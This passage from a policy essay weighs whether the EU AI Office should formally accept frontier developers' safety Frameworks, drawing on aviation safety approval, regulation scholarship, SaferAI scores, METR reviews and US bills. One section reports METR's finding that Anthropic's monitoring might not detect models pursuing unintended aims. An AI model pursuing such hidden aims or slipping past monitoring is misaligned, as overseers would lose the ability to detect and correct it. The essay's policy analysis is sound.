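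The Office can also learn about such a developer from others. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that it has opened a complaint tool for the public, a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool may be the most useful for Frameworks. An employee who knows that a developer skipped an evaluation could report it, and the Office could then request the developer's yearly assessment of whether it followed its Framework. 高 also reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of one incident from a company's blog post. Benifei urged the Office to use its powers more actively.

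Once the Office has an answer, it does not have to tell the developer what it thinks. In the example, an official might phone to say that four days was too short. The developer might then amend its Framework to promise evaluators three weeks and a version of the model without safeguards, and give the Office the new text. The Framework would be better, but outsiders would not know that the earlier one had been weak, and other developers would not learn that the Office considered four days too short.

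If the problem were more serious, the Commission would normally hold a structured dialogue with the developer before ordering it to do anything. According to Cornelißen, the developer could offer commitments, which the Commission could then make binding. These commitments would resemble an approved plan for correcting an aviation finding. But the Commission only reaches this stage with a developer it already has concerns about, so a developer that gave good answers could wait indefinitely for confirmation.

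On 9 October, Virkkunen said she was assessing the responses to the August requests. By 6 December, almost 15 weeks after the requests, the Commission had not published any conclusions. A developer that replied in September could have released another model by then without knowing whether the Office was satisfied with its answers.

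## Whether AI frameworks should need formal acceptance

The five procedures below run roughly from the strictest to the lightest.

| Route | What the organisation submits | What the regulator must do | What waits on it | What the organisation may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU airline certificate** | An application with manuals, a description of its management system and a signed statement of compliance | Assess the system, audit the airline and decide whether to issue the certificate | The first commercial flight | Train staff and fly demonstration flights |
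| **FAA manufacturer plan** | An implementation plan for its SMS | Decide whether to approve the plan | Only the plan's approved status | Keep building aircraft or, if it is new, get its production certificate |
| **FAA charter declaration** (existing operators) | A signed declaration of compliance | Acknowledge and record it | Nothing | Keep flying |
| **EU declared operator** | A standard declaration form | Check that the form is complete and acknowledge it | Nothing | Start operating once it has sent the form |
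| **AI Framework** | The Framework, within five business days of confirming it | Keep it confidential | Nothing | Train, release and sell its models |

Only the European airline has to wait for a decision before it can do business. The FAA must also decide on a manufacturer's plan, but production continues in the meantime. A rule on accepting Frameworks would therefore have to settle both whether the AI Office must reach a decision and whether a company may release a model before it does. Some objections to acceptance apply only if the release has to wait.

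### What a decision would add

If the AI Office had to decide whether to accept each Framework, its staff would have to read it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) studies rules that require companies to plan how they will control their own risks, instead of prescribing equipment or limiting the harm companies may cause. SMS rules and the Code both work this way. A regulator can approve each plan before the company uses it, keep the plans on file without approving them, or look at a plan during an inspection or after an accident. The AI Office keeps Frameworks on file and may look at them later.

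Without formal acceptance, nobody may read a Framework closely until something has gone wrong. Under US oil storage rules in the early 1980s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed a company's spill prevention plan only if the company had a spill, according to *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982). At least a professional engineer had to certify the plan beforehand. The Code requires no such certification for a Framework. A duty to decide whether to accept a Framework would not guarantee careful reading, but an official would have to sign the decision, and auditors could later compare the reasons for it with what the company did.

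Acceptance would also give developers some legal certainty. Currently, a signatory can work for years with a risk tier it believes is strict enough, and learn that the Office disagrees only when the Office opens proceedings. If the Office had accepted the tier in 2027, it could not easily object to it in 2028 without new evidence.

Formal acceptance would also benefit the Office. Braithwaite, a criminologist, proposed that each company write rules for its own circumstances, and that an agency approve them or send them back if they were too weak. The company's internal inspectors would enforce the rules, but breaking them would be a legal offence. Braithwaite found early versions of this in several industries, including aviation, where airlines proposed procedures for each new route and the national authority approved and enforced them.

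If Frameworks needed formal acceptance, developers could face serious penalties for departing from them. A US court sentenced a coal company official to sixty days in prison for not following a roof-support plan that the Labor Department had approved. The roof had fallen and killed a miner. Chrysler had to pay penalties for departing from the specifications in its emissions certificates, although it argued that its cars still met the federal limits. If a developer skipped an outside evaluation that its accepted Framework required, the Commission could similarly penalise it without having to show that the model was dangerous. This would need a change in the law, since under the Code a company can largely decide for itself what its Framework commits it to.

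Acceptance could also catch mistakes while they are easy to correct. Suppose a developer's Framework says that a model reaches the highest tier for cyber offence when it gives attackers "significant help", but names no test for this. An official could return the Framework the same day and ask for a measurable threshold. After the model's release, the developer could argue that no result had ever amounted to significant help, and thousands of customers might already have built products on the model.

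### Objections to acceptance

People may trust an accepted Framework more than it deserves. The FAA accepted the SMSs of Southwest and Boeing, and investigators later found serious weaknesses in how both companies used them. A hospital choosing an AI model might take "accepted by the AI Office" to mean that the model is safe. The Office could reduce this misunderstanding by stating what its acceptance covered, for example that it had found the tiers measurable but had no evidence yet on whether the company carried out its evaluations. Many customers would still notice only the word "accepted". But receiving Frameworks without accepting them hasn't prevented this kind of misunderstanding either, since some readers already believe that the Commission confirms each one.

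A second worry is that companies would leave the hard thinking to the regulator. An Australian drug company executive told Braithwaite in an interview that if the company fudged a result, it was the health department's job to find out. An American executive said that when colleagues could not agree whether a drug was safe, they sometimes let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decide. Braithwaite answered that companies find it harder to disown rules they have written themselves. That is a fair answer for Frameworks, as long as officials send weak passages back instead of rewriting them. If the Office dictated the tiers, a developer could blame the Office when one turned out to be too lenient.

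ICAO deals with the legal side by noting that the company keeps its responsibilities, and the Commission could put the same statement in every acceptance letter. Keeping the Office impartial would be harder. An official who had accepted a Framework would be embarrassed to find it inadequate a year later, and so might look less hard for problems. Other officials could do the later checks, though this is difficult in a small unit.

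The shortage of expertise is a more practical problem. Coglianese and Lazer describe US meat plants where government inspectors were always on site but didn't know enough about microbial contamination to judge a plant's food safety plan. They could judge only whether the plant followed it. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans.

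The AI Office would probably have at most 15 Frameworks to review, whereas one US chemical safety rule that Coglianese and Lazer studied covered more than 25,000 facilities. Braithwaite reports that officials could approve most coal mine plans with a couple of days' work, and that innovative plans took up to 30 days of staff time. At 30 days each, reviewing 15 Frameworks would occupy about two people for a year. If each review took ten times as long, the work would need about 20 people, more than half of the Office's evaluation unit. The Office could probably manage the smaller workload, but the larger one would leave it little time to test models or follow up incidents.

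Frameworks also change quickly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three documents from Anthropic within ten months: version 2.2 of its main safety policy in May 2025, a separate compliance framework in December, and version 3 of the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists further changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. If the Office took a year over each decision, it would be accepting documents that the company had already replaced. Coglianese and Lazer saw the same danger in food safety, where a slow regulator either locks companies into old plans or lets them use new ones that nobody has reviewed.

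European aviation partly solves this by requiring prior approval only for certain changes. A Framework might need prior approval only for changes to the tiers, the acceptance criteria and the list of people who can authorise a release. A company could tighten a tier immediately but would have to wait for approval before loosening one.

Fast changes can also be the ones that most need outside review. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft Framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber evaluations exceeded the thresholds in the draft. xAI may have had good reasons for the change, but an official with the power to refuse it would at least have asked for them.

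The most serious difficulty may be that there is still no agreed test of whether a Framework is adequate. Braithwaite assumed that the legislature would set minimum standards and that agencies would ratify a company's rules only if they met them. Some limits should not be negotiable, such as the maximum amount of dust in a coal mine. The AI Act sets no equivalent limit for risks such as the chance that a model helps someone make a pathogen, and the Code leaves each developer to choose its own criteria. The Office could reasonably refuse a Framework with no measurable tiers, but it would find it harder to refuse one whose tiers were measurable but too lenient, because the developer could ask which limit it had exceeded.

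Legislators would have to set a common limit, and writing one is hard. A July 2026 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent officials could apply that test to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

### When it is worth approving a plan

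Coglianese and Lazer's simple model of a company's incentives helps to show what a regulator would need to review. Planning costs the company C, and carrying out the plan brings it a payoff M, which can be negative. The company learns M only by planning. Before that, it has only an expected payoff, E(M). The government can penalise the company for not planning, or for planning and then not carrying out the plan.

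| Is planning worthwhile for the company? | Is acting on the plan worthwhile? | What the government has to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, E(M) is greater than C | Yes, M is positive | Neither |
| No, E(M) is less than C | Yes, M is positive | Planning |
| Yes, E(M) is greater than C | No, M is negative | Acting on the plan |
| No, E(M) is less than C | No, M is negative | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is probably the most common. They also show how enforcement can discourage a company from looking for problems. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. E(M) is then $100,000, and the company will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a hazard the regulator will make the company fix at a cost of $2 million, E(M) falls to minus $100,000, and the company is better off not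 looking.

An AI developer that tests its model for dangerous capabilities is in a similar position. A result above one of its tiers could force it to delay a release worth far more than $2 million. This gives it a reason to test lightly, or to set the tier so high that no result is likely to reach it. Developers also have reasons to test well, including their reputations and their employees' concerns, but these do not fully reflect the harm that a failure could do to strangers.

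Frameworks therefore seem to belong in the last row of the table. That supports an early review of how a developer tests its models and where it places its tiers, because it can use these choices to avoid unwelcome results. The regulator also has to check later whether the developer acted on what it found, so approving the document would not be enough.

Coglianese and Lazer give four considerations for deciding how early a regulator should get involved, and three of them favour early involvement with Frameworks. First, if the criteria for a good plan are unclear, it helps to discuss them before the company has finished. The lack of an agreed test is therefore partly an argument for early review, although they also warn that vague criteria make enforcement arbitrary and let some inspectors favour the companies they oversee. Second, a company that might hide or soften its findings is more likely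 to plan seriously if the regulator takes part. Third, a regulator that sees many plans learns lessons it can pass on, and the AI Office could do this without revealing whose Frameworks they came from.

The fourth consideration is the regulator's resources. Canada approved fish processors' safety plans in advance, but the US FDA, which had less money for the work, examined them during inspections. Three years after the US rule took effect, most US processors' plans did not comply. This shows that requiring plans can produce many bad ones, but it doesn't prove that prior approval works better without a comparable figure for Canada.

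A regulator with few experts can also choose where to use them. Braithwaite expected aviation authorities to approve standard procedures fairly quickly for a common route such as New York to London, and hoped they would examine unusual routes with great care. Braithwaite partly attributed the crash of an Air New Zealand aircraft in Antarctica, with 257 people aboard, to a lack of such care. The AI Office could likewise spend little time on how a developer updates its Framework and much more on its loss-of-control tier, where nobody has much experience.

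### Attempts to judge Frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk management organisation, have scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the developer states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological risk. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, 50% if it covers it moderately well, and 100% if the coverage could hardly be better. One researcher first scored three of the four groups of criteria, another scored the fourth, and two more checked all the results for consistency.

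The last column of the table shows what a developer would score if it adopted the best provision among the twelve for each criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median | Highest score | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
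| **Overall** | **18%** | **34% (Anthropic)** | **54%** |

Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were more useful for developers' own risk management than for holding developers to account.

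The scores are low partly because the criteria describe an ideal borrowed from much older industries. Another reason for caution is that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers also assessed public documents, and a Framework that a developer has written for the AI Office may be more detailed. Rankings also depend on the method. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20% because it also considered what the companies did outside their frameworks.

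Most importantly for acceptance, the researchers scored whether a commitment was there, not how good it was. A developer could score well for a clearly defined threshold that was too high to catch a dangerous model. On aviation's four-level scale, they were mostly testing for "present". Their work suggests that trained reviewers can do this from the text alone and explain each score, which would be more than the AI Office has to do now.

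It also shows how hard it is to choose a pass mark. All twelve developers would have failed at 50%, while most would have passed at 15% with frameworks that the researchers found vague. The Office might do better to require, for each element, something close to the best current practice among comparable developers. Developers could not easily claim that this standard was impossible to meet, and it would fit the Code's requirement that a Framework be at least state of the art. This approach would work better for governance than for risk analysis, where even the best provisions combined reach only 39%.

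A reviewer needs more than the published text to judge quality. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had some access beyond the published text at Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims Anthropic had not intended. The argument concerned particular models as of July 2026, so it is closer to a Model Report than to a Framework.

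Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. The AI Office gets unredacted Frameworks, so it would be better able than most outsiders to notice such a difference.

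The reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought its argument was inadequate. A simple decision to accept or reject would not capture this result well. An authority in their position would have to make clear whether it was accepting the conclusion or the argument.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review. It did neither, and they made only minor changes after its comments. A regulator should not have to work under a company's veto, even if the company does not use it.

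A company and a reviewer can also disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but they thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Even if the AI Office had accepted the threshold as well defined, it would still have had to determine whether the models had crossed it.

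Readers of METR's work cannot fully check that judgement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance. An official bound by confidentiality could see such evidence and act on it, but the public would have to trust the official.

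Outside review can also improve documents. In May 2026, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of an earlier Anthropic report, and expected the company to change its public version in the ways the updated review anticipated. The AI Office could have a similar effect by sending comments, whether or not it formally accepted the framework.

### Approving a plan for the unfinished parts

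The Office could borrow the FAA's procedure for manufacturers and approve a plan for the parts of a Framework that a developer cannot yet finish. Stelling and colleagues found that developers mostly described their defences against loss of control as open research directions, so it would make little sense to accept these as finished controls. A developer could instead submit a plan listing the experiments it would run, the people responsible, the dates, and what it would do if the research failed. The Office would approve the plan or send it back.

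The developer would get an early answer, and the Office would have something definite to check a year later. But a plan would not make current models safer. The FAA can more safely let a new manufacturer finish its SMS later because it certifies the aircraft's design separately. Nobody has to approve an AI model's design, so a plan would be a poor substitute for controls that a developer needs today. For this approach to work, the developer should also have to explain why it can safely release its current models before completing the plan.

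### A declaration by a named executive

A declaration would take much less work than formal acceptance. A senior executive would sign a statement that the Framework meets the Code and that the company has followed it, and attach the yearly assessment. Officials would then learn about skipped evaluations without having to ask.

Braithwaite proposed something similar in 1982. Every quarter, a company's compliance director would declare that the company had corrected every violation the director had found, or that the director had reported it to the government. The director would also have to report whenever managers overruled them, and failing to do so would be a crime. Similarly, an AI developer's head of risk would have to tell the Office when the chief executive released a model against their advice. This would give the Office evidence that is hard to find in any Framework.

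An honest executive can still sign a declaration for a weak Framework, just as a US charter operator can sign one for a weak SMS. A declaration makes it harder to ignore the Framework or lie about it, but the developer does not learn from it whether the Framework's tiers are strict enough.

### Compliance reviews by outsiders

The Office could also rely on third parties for some of the checking. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) examines reviews in which an independent firm checks whether a developer follows its own framework. Anthropic and G42 had committed to such reviews by May 2025.

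Homewood and colleagues suggest three levels of review. In the lightest, a large accounting firm compares public documents and organisation charts with the framework, at no fixed time, and the developer announces only that a review took place. The second adds an evaluation firm, internal procedures, staff interviews and a yearly schedule. In the third, accountants and technical experts also examine the developer's systems, and the developer publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in the most important areas. Delaying those actions until the developer complies would give the reviewer some of the power that an aviation authority has over a new airline.

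Employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have kept from their managers. But reviewers also create risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a case in which an insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One. Someone who stole a frontier model could do much more harm, so a developer has good reason to closely control what reviewers can see. The developer could also use security as an excuse to show them very little.

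The developer would normally choose and pay the reviewer, which would give the reviewer a reason to be lenient. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the regulator then has to supervise both the company and its auditor. The AI Office could reduce this problem by approving a list of reviewers, assigning them to developers itself, and repeating a few of their reviews each year.

Even a very good compliance review would establish only whether a developer follows its Framework. Homewood and colleagues distinguish it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risks. A developer with a far too lenient tier for biological risk could pass every compliance review by following its Framework exactly. Outside firms could do much of the checking of whether a Framework is operating, so that the Office's few experts could concentrate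 on whether it is suitable.

### Acceptance in stages

The AI Office could decide in stages, just as ICAO lets aviation authorities leave safety indicators until later. For a first Framework, it could decide within, say, 60 days whether each required element was present and suitable. After the developer's first yearly assessment, it could decide whether the evaluations and safeguards were operating. It might judge effectiveness later, using incident reports and its own tests of the developer's models.

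The Office would need a deadline for its decisions, and silence should not count as acceptance. If the Office missed the deadline, the developer could continue without waiting for a decision. The public record would show that the Office had not decided, so that nobody mistook the missed deadline for a favourable finding.

The Office may not need to make releases wait for acceptance, at least at first. It could instead allow the Code's lighter treatment of models similar to a safe reference model only if it had accepted the developer's Framework. A developer confident in its work would then want a decision, much as a European airline with a good record can hope for less frequent audits. This would give the Office much less power than blocking releases would, and a developer that cared only about speed might do without the lighter treatment.

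Blocking a release would be easier to justify for the worst failures in a Framework. If a Framework had no tier at all for biological risk, an official could confirm this in an afternoon, without agreement on what the tier should be. The Office could block releases until the developer added one, and handle disagreements about where the tier should lie through comments and later decisions.

### US laws and proposals

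California relies on publication. Its law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, which must also cover models they use only internally, according to Stelling and colleagues. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

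Publication lets researchers, journalists and competitors look for weaknesses, and SaferAI's scores show that some of them will. In the EU, the AI Office may be the only outside reader of the full Framework, so it matters more whether its officials study it. But a developer can leave sensitive details out of a published framework, and outsiders can't require it to answer their questions. Publication and submission to the Office could complement each other if the Office also read the published criticism.

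Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which was not law as of 4 December 2026, would be much stricter than either. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had also argued for independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks.

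The bill would have the government approve models, whereas accepting a Framework concerns the organisation that makes them. Aviation regulators judge both the product and its maker. A regulator that approved only models could stop a dangerous release without finding out why the developer had thought the model was safe. It would also have to make a new decision for every covered model, often while a company waited to start selling it.
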